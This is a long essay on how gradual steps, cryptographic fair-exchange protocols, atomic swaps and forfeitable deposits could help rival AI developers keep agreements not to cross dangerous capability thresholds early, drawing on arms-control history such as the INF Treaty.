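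An outside penalty of 20 for cheating is enough to deter cheating at all five equal steps, whereas destroying everything at once would require a penalty of 100. The shrinking steps require a penalty of only 5, because there is very little to gain by cheating at the last step, and at every earlier step the gain from cheating exceeds the value still to come by less than 5.

Another solution is to have no last step. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied a game with no final date in which two players can raise their level of cooperation in every period but never lower it. When costs and benefits are proportional to the amount of cooperation, each step on the best path is a fixed fraction of the one before. That fraction is the cost of a player's own step divided by the product of *δ* and the benefit of the other player's step. With the missile figures it is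 1/(0.9 × 2), or about 0.56, so the countries destroy roughly 44 missiles, then 25, 14, 8 and 4. After five steps they have destroyed 95%, and they keep approaching 100% without reaching it. If *δ* is one half or less, they never destroy any missiles.

Often, though, each further step requires a larger sacrifice. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, a player gains the other's level of cooperation and loses half the square of its own. Full cooperation (a level of 1) would be best for both. But at *δ* = 0.8, the players reach a level of 0.4 in the first period and never exceed 0.8, because near full cooperation another joint step adds almost nothing to their payoffs, while a player that skips it still avoids a sizable loss.

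The steps in the actual treaties grew rather than shrank. START I's warhead ceiling fell by 1,200 in the second phase and by 1,950 in the third. The chemical weapons timetable began with 1%, continued with 19% and 25%, and left 55% for the last three years, when a party that cheated had the least remaining cooperation to lose. The annex partly explains this pattern by citing "confidence-building in the early part" and the gradual acquisition of experience, both of which favour a small start. Schelling similarly recommended small preliminary bargains because they let each side find out whether the other can be trusted. In Lockwood and Thomas's model, the players already know each other's payoffs, so they don't need to find this out.

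Countries still completed the large final steps of both treaties, though late in the chemical case. This is weak evidence that phasing alone made the treaties hold, because the Cold War had ended, many of the weapons were old and expensive to keep, and the United States was paying for part of Russia's dismantling. The countries may have had little to gain by cheating at any step. They also expected to go on dealing with each other, so they still had something to lose by cheating at the last one.

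### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. On-site inspections ended in 2001, as planned, but the ban had no end date.

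American intelligence believes that Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) describes how Russia allegedly disguised the tests. It first fired the missile to a range well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired it to a range under 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Neither test looked like a violation by itself, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

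The United States had spotted suspicious activity by 2008. The Obama administration began telling members of Congress about it in late 2011 and raised it with Russia in 2013. It made the accusation public in July 2014, without naming the missile or giving its evidence. Russia completed its flight tests by 2015 and apparently deployed the missile in December 2016. The United States may have needed only about three years to become suspicious, but it then took five years to confront Russia and eleven to leave the treaty.

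For much of that time the two governments argued over whether the missile existed. According to an article setting out the American case in The Moscow Times (2019), officials had raised the issue more than thirty times and technical experts had met six times. Russia admitted that the 9M729 existed only after the United States published its designation in late 2017, and then insisted that the missile could not fly as far as 500 kilometres. It also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's Special Verification Commission met in 2016 and 2017, but it consisted of the treaty's own members and had no neutral judge. In January 2019 Russia reportedly offered to demonstrate the missile's range if the United States gave a demonstration involving the Romanian launchers. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the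 missile.

The United States escalated its response gradually. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced economic measures and research on a missile of its own. It suspended the treaty in February 2019, Russia did the same, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile at a range the treaty had banned.

Ending the treaty was a poor punishment, because it also freed Russia to deploy the 9M729 openly. A threat to stop cooperating works only on a country that values future cooperation, and Russia may not have valued it much. Vladimir Putin had complained since 2007 that other countries were building missiles that Russia had given up. The treaty failed over the violation even though James Mattis, then the American defence secretary, didn't think it gave Russia a "significant military advantage".

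Slow detection makes the step-size condition harder to meet. If a country notices cheating one step late, its rival can skip two steps instead of one. In the example with equal steps, skipping the last two saves 20 plus another 18 after discounting. The penalty also arrives a step later, so it has to be about 42 instead of 20 to deter cheating.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, the arms control analysts Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments discussed a successor.

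Those talks had not produced one when the six months ended. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. The newspaper's source said the two countries were by then holding no dialogue on the subject.

On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that it had no timetable. As of December 2026, no treaty limits the size of any of the three countries' strategic arsenals.

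Unequal stockpiles are one obstacle. Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building weapons, the Chinese ask whether he would cut 2,000 of his own. Xi's statement before the summit did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks, which may leave some room for a deal. But a timetable based on percentages would preserve the American and Russian advantage for years, and one based on equal ceilings would require those two countries to make almost all the early cuts.

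### From missiles to AI capabilities

START I allowed each side 6,000 warheads, which gave a country that complied a large margin of safety if its rival cheated. Hiding another 100 would have added less than 2% to the rival's arsenal and left the complying country fully able to retaliate, so the gain from cheating stayed small at every step. An AI developer may have no such margin if a rival's small lead in automated research can compound.

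Arms inspectors could also watch a launcher being cut up and subtract it from the total. Deleting a model is less final, since the developer keeps the know-how and perhaps a hidden copy. The difference is easy to exaggerate, because Russian engineers still knew how to build missiles after 2,692 were destroyed, and Russia had a new one within about 25 years. Destroying the missiles still delayed rearmament, since a country has to develop, test and produce a missile before it can deploy it in numbers. Retraining a deleted model could take months, and restoring a hidden copy could take much less time.

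The most serious problem is that a capability may arrive all at once. Lockwood and Thomas give an example in which each player's benefit rises smoothly with the other's cooperation, then jumps when that cooperation is complete. However patient the players are, they never cooperate fully, because after the final step neither can expect further gains from the other. Their average payoff approaches 0.5, compared with 1.5 under full cooperation. For AI developers, the jump would be in what they could gain by cheating. If automated research brings most of the advantage in one model generation, dividing the approach to it into ten stages makes the first nine safer but barely reduces the temptation to cheat at the tenth.

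When an act cannot be divided, Schelling advised attaching consequences to the preparations for it. "The man who would kick a dog", Schelling wrote, should face a modest punishment for each step towards the dog, even though being near it does no harm. AI developers could similarly agree to limit something that comes before the dangerous capability and that others can measure, such as the amount of computing power used in training. START I's negotiators made much the same choice when they counted launchers instead of warheads. However, they could use flight tests to determine how many warheads a missile could carry, whereas a better training method could give a developer much more capability from the same amount of computing power.

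## Signing contracts at a distance: fair exchange in cryptography

Suppose companies A and B have agreed on the wording of a contract and must sign it over the internet. If A sends its signature first, B holds a binding promise and has given nothing for it. B can delay, use A's signature to get a better offer elsewhere, or never sign. B would face the same risk by going first. In person, they would each sign a copy and swap, but over a network neither can be sure of getting a reply.

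Cryptographers have studied the problem of fair exchange since about 1980. A fair exchange protocol gives both parties what they wanted from each other or gives neither anything. A signature resembles a capability that arrives all at once, because a partial signature isn't binding. Rival AI developers would face the same problem if crossing a threshold together required them to exchange signed undertakings, test results or keys simultaneously.

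### Sealed scores

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagined a divorced couple in different cities who want to toss a coin by phone to decide who gets the car. Neither will believe the other's report of a toss, but they can use a commitment scheme, which works like a sealed envelope. In the commit phase, the first person fixes a value, here heads or tails, without showing it. The second then guesses. In the reveal phase, the first person opens the envelope and the second checks the contents. As Boneh and Naor (2000) explain in *Timed Commitments*, the first person must be unable to change the value after committing, and the second must learn nothing about it before the reveal.

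Suppose developers A and B have each run their newest model on the same test of automated research. They want to compare scores, but each worries that the other will adjust its figure after seeing the first one. They can use a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that a good hash function turns into the same string. The exchange has four steps:

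1. A writes down its name, its score of 71.4 and a long random number, hashes all three together and sends B the result.
2. B does the same with its own name, its score of 64.9 and a random number of its own.
3. A sends B its score and random number. B hashes them with A's name and checks that the result matches what A sent in step 1.
4. B sends its score and random number, and A checks them in the same way.

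The random number stops B from guessing A's score. If scores run from 0 to 100 with one decimal place, only 1,001 are possible, so without the random number B could hash them all in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. A random number of 256 bits (binary digits) raises the number of combinations to 1,001 × 2²⁵⁶, far too many to try. The name stops B from returning A's hash in step 2, waiting for A to open it and then claiming the same score.

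The commitment stops B from changing its score, but B can still walk away after step 3 without revealing it. B then knows that A scored 71.4, while A has only a hash, and B's random number now keeps A from guessing B's score.

### Why somebody always holds the advantage

Reordering the messages doesn't help. Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi proved this in 1980, and *Fair Exchange* (Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, 2003) retells the proof. Suppose A first has enough information to produce B's signature after round *n*. B will send the last message A needs only if B can already produce A's signature, so B must have gained that ability in an earlier round. Between those two rounds, B can stop and leave A without B's signature. Adding rounds only changes when this happens. Exact fairness therefore requires a trusted third party, an outsider on whom both sides rely. Pagnia and Gärtner had also devoted a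 1999 report to this conclusion.

The proof treats a signature as something a party either has or lacks. In *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts*, Even, Goldreich and Lempel (1985) aimed for a weaker form of fairness. At every moment, each party should need about the same amount of computing to work out the other's signature, so that neither gains much by stopping.

### Releasing a secret bit by bit

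Suppose two parties, A and B, have each locked their signature with an 80-bit key and take turns sending one bit of their keys. After 40 bits each, both have about a trillion possible keys left to try. If B stops just after receiving A's next bit, B has half a trillion left and A has a trillion, so A needs twice as long as B to find the other's key. This resembles Schelling's advice to split a large donation into small ones, except that each bit halves the remaining work.

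A dishonest party could send false bits, and the other party wouldn't know until the end. Even and colleagues prevent this with pairs of keys. Each party creates, say, 20 pairs and signs a declaration that the contract binds it if the other party can produce both keys from any one pair. It then sends one key from each pair by "oblivious transfer", a method that hides from the sender which key arrived. Finally, the parties release all their keys in parallel, bit by bit.

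If A falsifies one key in a pair, there is an even chance that B already holds the true version and notices. To leave B without a usable pair, A would have to falsify a key in all 20, and its chance of escaping notice would be one in 2²⁰, about one in a million. Blum's *How to Exchange (Secret) Keys* (1983) had independently proposed a similar protocol, but it relied on specific assumptions about number theory, one of which other researchers soon showed to be false. Even and colleagues' protocol needed only general assumptions about encryption.

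Both sides must also have similar computing power, which Even and colleagues call the "Equal Resources Assumption". The work of trying keys is easy to divide among machines, so the side with more machines finishes sooner. If B has 1,000 times A's computing power and stops the exchange with one hour of searching left, A needs 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. *Fair Secure Two-Party Computation* identifies the same weakness in protocols that open commitments bit by bit. Frontier developers own widely different amounts of computing power, and an outsider may not know how much a state project has.

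### How much a quitter can gain

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, calculated a minimum unfairness for any coin-toss protocol with a fixed number of rounds. Two parties exchange messages for *r* rounds and then each announces heads or tails. If both are honest, they always announce the same result. If one stops early, the other must still announce a result, because otherwise a party could cancel any toss it was about to lose. Cleve proved that one of the parties can always shift the probability of the other's result by at least 1/(8*r* + 2). With ten rounds, it can raise the chance of the side it wants from 50% to at least 51.2%. The guaranteed gain never reaches zero, but with 1,000 rounds it falls to about a hundredth of a percentage point.

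The proof uses what each party would announce if the other quit. Let *aᵢ* be A's announcement if B quits at round *i*, and *bᵢ* be B's announcement if A quits just after round *i*. Before any messages are sent, these announcements are independent, so if both are fair, they match half the time. By the end they always match, so the probability of a match must rise from 1/2 to 1 in 2*r* steps, one per message.

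A cheat can exploit this climb. Suppose A wants heads. At round *i* it works out *aᵢ*. If this is heads, A sends one more message and then quits, leaving B with *bᵢ*. If it is tails, A quits at once and leaves B with *bᵢ*₋₁. When *bᵢ* is more likely than *bᵢ*₋₁ to match *aᵢ*, this pushes B towards heads. The gain from this strategy, added to the gain from its mirror image for tails, is

P(*aᵢ* = *bᵢ*) − P(*aᵢ* = *bᵢ*₋₁)

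which is exactly how far the chance of a match rises at that step. B has corresponding strategies. Added over all the rounds, the gains come to one half, and there are 4*r* strategies to share them, so at least one gains 1/(8*r*) or more. Cleve adds one further strategy, quitting at the very start, to cover protocols whose fallback results aren't fair to begin with. That makes 4*r* + 1 strategies and gives the bound of 1/(8*r* + 2).

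Since a perfect coin toss is impossible in a fixed number of rounds, so is a perfectly fair exchange of secret bits. With such an exchange, A and B could toss a perfect coin by each choosing a bit at random, swapping them and calling the result heads if they matched. If the swap failed, neither would have learned the other's bit, and an honest party could toss a coin of its own.

Larger groups can tolerate some cheating. Under a standard assumption about encryption, protocols that Cleve cites let a group toss an almost perfectly fair coin as long as fewer than half its members cheat. Cleve's theorem shows that this is impossible if half or more cheat. Five developers could therefore tolerate two cheats, but two developers could not tolerate any, because one cheat is half the group.

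### Locks that open after a known amount of work

Boneh and Naor removed the advantage of owning more machines. Their timed commitment hides a value that the receiver can recover without the sender's help, but only through a long calculation that can't be split among many machines.

The calculation repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *N*. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers finish no sooner than one. The sender has a shortcut because it knows the two prime numbers that multiply to make *N*. Suppose *N* is 77, which is 7 × 11, and the calculation starts with 2 and squares it ten times, which raises it to the power 1,024. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to do all ten squarings, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows the primes can divide 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11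 − 1), or 60, keep the remainder of 4 and work out 2⁴, which is also 16.

In practice *N* has hundreds of digits, and Boneh and Naor expected the number of squarings to lie between 2³⁰ and 2⁵⁰. At ten million squarings a second, 2⁴⁰ would take about 30 hours. The sender uses the final results to scramble its message. It also proves to the receiver that the calculation will recover the message, so the receiver doesn't have to run it for 30 hours to find out.

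Timed commitments would solve the problem with the sealed scores. If B walks away after learning A's score, A can force B's envelope open and have B's score the next day. The parties need a submission deadline so that both envelopes arrive well before anyone could force one open. Boneh and Naor propose the same arrangement for auctions, where a dishonest auctioneer could otherwise plant several false bids and open only the useful ones. Similarly, if a developer submitted sealed scores for several models and opened only the most flattering, its rivals could force open the rest.

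The deadline is also why Boneh and Naor's protocol can toss a coin with negligible bias in only three messages, despite Cleve's theorem. A sends a timed commitment to a bit, B replies with a bit of its own, and A opens the commitment. The cheater in Cleve's proof has to work out its fallback result before it decides whether to quit. Here B can work out its fallback result only by forcing the commitment open, and by then the deadline for its reply has passed. If A refuses to open the commitment, B can force it open and the result of the toss still counts.

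For contracts, each party hides its signature behind a series of locks, each of which takes about twice as many squarings to open as the next. The parties take turns removing their hardest remaining lock. If one stops, the other needs at most about twice as long to finish, however many machines the party that stopped has. A faster chip still helps, so the two sides need processors of similar speed, which is easier to arrange than data centres of similar size. The method also fails if anyone finds the prime factors of *N*, because they could then open the locks immediately.

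The gradual approach needs many rounds to keep either side's advantage small. Boneh and Naor proved that if forging a signature takes *W* times as long as making one, a protocol with *k* rounds leaves an advantage of at least *W* to the power 1/*k*. With *W* at 2⁵⁰, ten rounds allow one side to finish 32 times as fast as the other in the worst case, and fifty rounds reduce this to twice as fast. Researchers are still improving timed commitments, the tool used in this approach. *Timed Commitments Revisited*, by Ambrona, Beunardeau and Toledo, offers a simpler definition and two new constructions.

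### A third party that acts only in a dispute

A trusted third party makes the exchange easy by collecting both sides' items, checking them and forwarding them. But it has to handle every exchange, and nobody can trade when it is offline. In an "optimistic" protocol, the parties deal directly with each other and call the third party only if something goes wrong. *Optimistic Fair Exchange in a Multi-user Setting* describes a simple version in which Alice gives Bob a partial signature, Bob does what he promised, and Alice completes the signature. If she refuses, the third party, called an arbitrator, completes it.

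*Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* (Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, 1998) presents a fuller protocol for two parties who each want the other's signature. A third party, T, publishes an encryption key so that anyone can write messages that only T can read. If all goes well, the exchange has seven steps, and T takes part in none of them.

1. A sends B a mathematical puzzle whose solution would give B A's signature. B can check this without being able to solve the puzzle.
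2. B sends A a puzzle of the same kind for its own signature.
3. A chooses a secret number and computes a tag from it, in a way that nobody can reverse. It then sends B the solution to its puzzle, encrypted for T, with a proof that the encryption contains the true solution. A label attached to it carries the tag and B's puzzle.
4. B checks the proof and sends A its own solution, encrypted for T with the same tag and a similar proof.
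5. A checks B's proof and sends its solution unencrypted.
6. B uses the solution to obtain A's signature and sends its own solution unencrypted.
7. A uses that solution to obtain B's signature.

The proofs in steps 3 and 4 work by spot checks. In each check, the sender encrypts a fresh random number for T and commits to the result. The receiver then chooses at random whether the sender must show how it made the encryption, or hand over the encryption and the sum of the random number and the solution. T could later decrypt the random number and subtract it from the sum to recover the solution. A sender without a true solution can prepare for either request but not both, so it passes all 40 checks only about once in a trillion attempts.

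If the exchange breaks down, T follows fixed rules. A can ask T to abort by revealing the number behind the tag, which only A knows. B can ask T to decrypt A's solution, but must give T the solution to its own puzzle, which T keeps for A. A can also ask T to decrypt B's solution. T decrypts nothing after it has recorded an abort, and it no longer allows an abort after it has decrypted a solution for either party.

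| What goes wrong | What the other party does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| B goes silent after step 3 | A asks T to abort | Neither gets a signature, or both do if B has already gone to T |
| A goes silent after step 4 | B asks T for A's solution | Both can get signatures, or neither does if A has already aborted |
| B goes silent after step 5 | A asks T for B's solution | Both get signatures |

Some earlier protocols relied on time limits, which left an honest party waiting if they were long and exposed it to cheating if they were short. Asokan and colleagues' protocol needs no clocks, since either party can go to T at any time. But T must be honest and must eventually answer. If T conspired with B, it could decrypt A's solution after step 3 and give A nothing. T must also keep a record of its decisions, in principle forever, so that it never aborts an exchange for one party and completes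 it for the other. The 1,024-bit keys in the paper's examples are too short for use today, but the steps would be the same with longer ones.

*A fair protocol for signing contracts*, by Michael Ben-Or and colleagues, describes a protocol that relies less on the third party. A judge is needed only if there is a dispute, and rules by a simple calculation without looking up earlier verdicts. The protocol works even if one side has far more computing power than the other. However, it is fair only in a probabilistic sense, meaning that if B has obtained A's signature, the chance that A can obtain B's is close to one.

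### What an exchange of strings can't show

All these protocols exchange strings of data. Two developers could use them to sign an agreement, swap test results or trade the keys to encrypted model weights. To trade weights, each developer would send the other its encrypted file in advance, and they would then exchange only the keys. But each would also need to know that the file it received contains the model the other described.

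That is hard to establish for anything less standard than a signature. Pagnia and colleagues describe a solution in which the third party inspects the item beforehand, encrypts it, and signs the encrypted version together with a description. An evaluator could do this for a model by testing the weights and then certifying the encrypted file. The certificate is only as reliable as the tests. In an example from Pagnia and colleagues, a buyer who wants a text on some subject checks it for a list of keywords, and a seller who sees the list can pass by stringing the words together. A developer that knew the evaluator's questions could likewise train a model to answer those and little else.

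Delay is also a problem, because news that a rival is about to cross a threshold can lose its value within a week, while a signature usually keeps its value. The protocol of Asokan and colleagues guarantees that an honest party eventually gets its item, but if T were unreachable for a month, a developer could receive its rival's warning after the rival had crossed. Pagnia and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware could check with the recipient that an item is still useful before releasing it, but their protocols don't cover time-sensitive items.

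These difficulties matter less than the fact that restraint isn't a string of data that developers can exchange. A developer that has secretly trained a forbidden model can still send everything an honest developer could send, including a signed statement that it has trained nothing. The other developer can't distinguish the two cases from the files it receives, so any proof about training runs has to use evidence from the data centres themselves.

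A developer also needs nothing from its rival to cross a threshold, whereas fair exchange works because each side lacks something the other holds. Developers could try to create that dependence by encrypting their finished models and giving each other part of the key, so that neither could run its model until both released their parts. This would bind a developer only if it had kept no unencrypted copy. Signing at the same moment also doesn't change the payoffs, so the agreement may still need a penalty, such as a lost deposit.

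### Who could be the third party

A third party for AI developers would have to be honest, reachable, and acceptable to rivals that may operate under different governments. An American agency might be acceptable to OpenAI and Anthropic but not to a Chinese developer. Several organisations in different countries could share the decryption key, so that none could decrypt anything alone. They would still have to agree on the order in which requests arrived, because otherwise A could get an abort from one of them while B got A's signature from the others.

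The third party could also do less. Even and colleagues mention a "cancellation center" that takes no part in the exchange and holds no secrets. The contract takes effect only if neither party cancels it within a stated period. A signs first, and if B fails to sign in return, A cancels. This might suit a joint crossing, which already has a date, and a public notice board could serve as the center. But it offers no protection for test results or weights, because cancelling doesn't erase a file that B already has.

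Secure hardware could replace an organisation. A protected chip can run a fixed program and show outsiders which program it is running, without letting even its owner see the data inside. The developers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the experts who checked the program, and believe that no government could break into the chip. If each developer kept such a chip in its own building, any of them could unplug theirs at a critical moment. The chip would keep a rival's secret locked until the exchange was complete, but it couldn't guarantee that the last message arrived.

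An AI model running inside the same kind of hardware could act as a mediator. Each developer would privately enter the pause it would accept and its conditions, and the model would output only whether the terms were compatible. Ordinary software could do this for simple numbers, while an AI model could also handle conditions in plain language and suggest compromises. Yes-or-no answers still reveal information. If A's true limit is one of 1,024 possible values, B can find it by submitting ten different offers, so the mediator would have to restrict the number of attempts.

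Applying T's rules takes no judgement, so a short program that everyone can inspect is safer for this than an AI model. A model could be more useful for checking whether an item matches its description, and Pagnia and colleagues note that one third party can check the items while another exchanges them. But many of the most capable models come from the companies that would be parties to the agreement, and a rival would have good reason to object if Claude judged whether Anthropic had delivered what it promised.

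## Deposits and assets held in escrow

A developer that crosses a threshold early may refuse to pay the penalty. To guard against this, each party can hand over something valuable at the start and get it back only if it keeps the agreement. This is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds an asset and releases it when agreed conditions are met. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a paper on the financial risks of AI agents, describes the everyday version, in which a buyer pays into an account. The seller gets the money after delivering the goods, and the buyer gets a refund if the goods never arrive. The paper distinguishes escrow from collateral, which one party pledges and forfeits if it fails to perform. A deposit against early crossing would be collateral held in escrow.

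### Swapping coins between two blockchains

A blockchain is a public record of who owns what, which many computers maintain together so that nobody can alter past entries. Many blockchains can also run smart contracts, which are programs that hold coins and pay them out under fixed conditions. Nobody can change or cancel a contract once it is published. But a contract on one blockchain can't check what happens on another, so if two people want to trade coins from different blockchains, whoever pays first may get nothing back. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps with HTLCs* (2020) notes that traders conventionally use a central exchange, which is fast but requires them to trust the exchange.

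In an atomic swap, either both transfers happen or neither does, so the parties don't need an escrow agent. Someone using the name TierNolan proposed the method on a Bitcoin forum in 2013. According to *Enhancing Blockchain Cross Chain Interoperability* (2025), it remained largely theoretical for four years but is now in practical use. Herlihy worked out the theory in *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (2018).

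The swap uses hashed time-locked contracts. Such a contract pays the recipient if they supply a secret number before a deadline, and otherwise refunds the sender. It stores only the hash of the secret, which is enough to recognise the right number. Suppose Alice wants to exchange her coins for Bob's. With the usual deadlines, the swap has four steps:

1. Alice chooses a secret number and hashes it. She puts her coins in a contract that pays Bob if he supplies the secret within 48 hours.
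2. Bob checks Alice's contract and copies the hash. He puts his coins in a contract on the other blockchain that pays Alice if she supplies the secret within 24 hours.
3. Alice gives the secret to Bob's contract and receives his coins. This makes the secret public.
4. Bob gives the secret to Alice's contract and receives her coins.

If both contracts expired at the same time, Alice could wait until the last minute to collect Bob's coins. Bob would learn the secret too late to use it, Alice's contract would refund her, and she would have both sets of coins. The later deadline on her contract gives Bob a day to respond, although if he misses it he loses his coins and gets none of hers. Alice also has to deposit first, because she knows the secret and could otherwise take Bob's coins without depositing her own.

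Exact fairness still requires a trusted third party here, and the two blockchains serve as one. They hold the coins, track the time, and make the secret public whenever Alice uses it, so she can't collect Bob's coins without revealing the secret he needs to collect hers.

Herlihy extends the method to three people. Carol sells her car for bitcoins, Bob supplies the bitcoins in return for another currency, and Alice supplies that currency in return for the car. Δ is the time it takes to publish a contract and have someone else notice it. Alice's contract expires after 6Δ, Bob's after 5Δ and Carol's after 4Δ, so Carol and Bob each have at least Δ to collect after their own asset is claimed. Herlihy proved that a larger swap works only if a chain of transfers leads from every party to every other. Otherwise some parties would be giving assets to people who give them nothing back, even indirectly,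 and would do better to leave those people out. Developers exchanging test results would have the same problem with one that received results but supplied none.

Herlihy's theorem assumes that a blockchain records every transfer of value, including the title to Carol's car. But a contract on a blockchain cannot detect when a developer crosses a capability threshold inside a data centre. Someone would have to inspect the data centre and submit the result to the contract, and the developers would have to trust that person.

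### A free option to withdraw

An atomic swap protects everyone's coins, but it doesn't require anyone to finish. Once Alice has deposited her coins, Bob can quit if they lose value, leaving them locked for 48 hours. Once Bob has deposited too, Alice can watch the market for most of a day before deciding whether to reveal the secret and complete the swap. Xue and Herlihy (2021), in *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions*, call quitting midway a sore loser attack.

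Suppose each side's coins are worth $100, and Bob's are equally likely to rise to $110 or fall to $90 before the deadline. If they rise, Alice completes the swap and gains $10. If they fall, she quits and loses nothing. Her right to wait is therefore worth $5 on average. *On the optionality and fairness of Atomic Swaps* (Han, Lin and Yu, 2019) shows that this right is equivalent to an American call option, a right to buy something at a fixed price at any time up to a deadline. Investors normally pay for such options, but Alice got hers for free. Han, Lin and Yu estimate the fair price at 2 to 3% of the asset's value for cryptocurrencies, and at about 0.3% for shares and ordinary currencies.

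Developers would have a similar option if they could withdraw from a joint crossing without charge until the last moment. A developer might stay in the agreement while its training was going badly and leave as soon as it had a breakthrough. This option would probably be worth more than Alice's, because an option's value generally rises with the time available and the agreement might last for months.

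As a remedy, Xue and Herlihy propose that Alice and Bob each deposit a small premium before depositing their coins. Suppose Alice should owe Bob $2 if she quits, and Bob should owe Alice $1 if he does. Bob deposits $1, but Alice has to deposit $3. If she never reveals the secret, Bob can't collect her coins. The evidence that this is her fault is on the other blockchain, where the contract holding Bob's premium can't read it, so that contract pays his $1 to Alice. Her $3 goes to Bob, which leaves him $2 ahead.

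One party has to make the first deposit without protection, but that deposit can be tiny. *Failure is (literally) an Option* (Engel, Herlihy and Xue, 2021) gives an example in which Bob first risks 1 coin, which protects Alice's deposit of 100, which in turn protects Bob's deposit of 1,000. As with Schelling's divided donation, the parties start with an amount they can afford to lose.

### Fining whoever stops

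Premiums of this kind compensate people for a delay, but cryptographers have also designed fines for a more serious kind of quitting, in which one party learns a result and then withholds it from the others. In *Secure Multiparty Computations on Bitcoin*, Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues (2013) created a sealed commitment whose owner must open it by a deadline or pay a fine. If the owner doesn't open it, the other party receives the money but can't force the commitment open, as they could with Boneh and Naor's timed commitments. Andrychowicz and colleagues used their commitment to build a lottery that needs no organiser, and carried out the transactions on the real Bitcoin network.

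Bentov and Kumaresan, in *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*, built their fines from a simpler component called claim-or-refund. One party makes a deposit that another can claim by publishing specified information before a deadline, and gets the money back if nobody claims it. Developers A and B, who have exchanged sealed test scores and now want to open them, could use it as follows:

1. A deposits $10 million, which B can claim by publishing both scores, with their random numbers, by Tuesday.
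2. B deposits $10 million, which A can claim by publishing its own score and random number by Monday.
3. A publishes its score and takes B's deposit.
4. B publishes both scores and takes A's deposit, so neither has gained or lost money.

If B stops responding after learning A's score in step 3, A keeps B's $10 million deposit and gets its own deposit back on Tuesday. If A stops responding before step 3, neither developer learns anything and both get their deposits back.

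Bentov and Kumaresan's protocols work for any number of parties, even if most of them are dishonest, and the number of deposits grows only in proportion to the number of parties. *Constant-Round Linear-Broadcast Secure Computation with Penalties* (2022) sets out the two guarantees behind such protocols. No honest party ever pays a penalty, and if someone learns the result and withholds it, everyone who misses out receives compensation. But Cleve's limit on fairness still applies, so B can learn A's score without revealing its own. The protocol only makes B pay $10 million for doing so, which B will do if silence is worth more to it.

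### How large a deposit must be

A computer can check with near certainty whether A published the right number by Monday. Inspectors looking for a secret training run will miss some breaches and may accuse innocent developers. Suppose a developer has made a deposit *D* and could gain *G* by cheating. Inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p* and wrongly penalise an honest developer with probability *f*. Compared with keeping the agreement and getting the deposit back, the developer can expect

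- *G* − *pD* if it cheats,
- −*fD* if it stays honest.

Honesty is at least as good as cheating when *G* − *pD* ≤ −*fD*. Provided that *p* is greater than *f*, this means

*D* ≥ *G*/(*p* − *f*)

If *G* is 10, *p* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.1, the deposit must be at least 20. At 20, a developer that cheats gains 10 and loses 12 on average, a net loss of 2. An honest developer also loses 2 on average, through false accusations. These accusations raise the required deposit because honest developers already have a 10% chance of losing it, so cheating adds only 50 percentage points to the risk. The table shows how the required deposit changes with the quality of inspection when *G* is 10.

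| Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of penalising an honest developer | Smallest deposit | Average loss to an honest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| 60% | 30% | 33.3 | 10 |
| 30% | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 20% | 10% | 100 | 10 |

If the two probabilities are equal, no deposit deters cheating, because a cheat is no more likely to lose its money than anyone else.

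The deposit needed to deter cheating grows in proportion to the gain from crossing early. If that gain were $100 billion, and inspectors caught 60% of cheats but wrongly flagged 10% of honest developers, the deposit would have to be $200 billion. An honest developer would then lose $20 billion on average and would refuse to sign unless the agreement was worth more than that to it. If inspections were poor enough, any deposit large enough to deter a cheat would also drive honest developers away. The parties could reduce their average losses by paying forfeited deposits to one another, but each would then profit from accusing the others falsely.

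Only breaches that inspectors discover before the deposit is returned count towards *p*. The United States took about six years to move from suspecting Russia of violating the INF Treaty to accusing it publicly, so a five-year deposit placed when the suspicions began would have been returned before the accusation. Crossing in stages would reduce the deposit needed, as it does for any other penalty.

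### A deposit from a state

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider escrow on a much larger scale. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they wouldn't attack first to stop it from getting such AI. In one of their more speculative proposals, the United States would give valuable resources to a third party and forfeit them if it broke its word.

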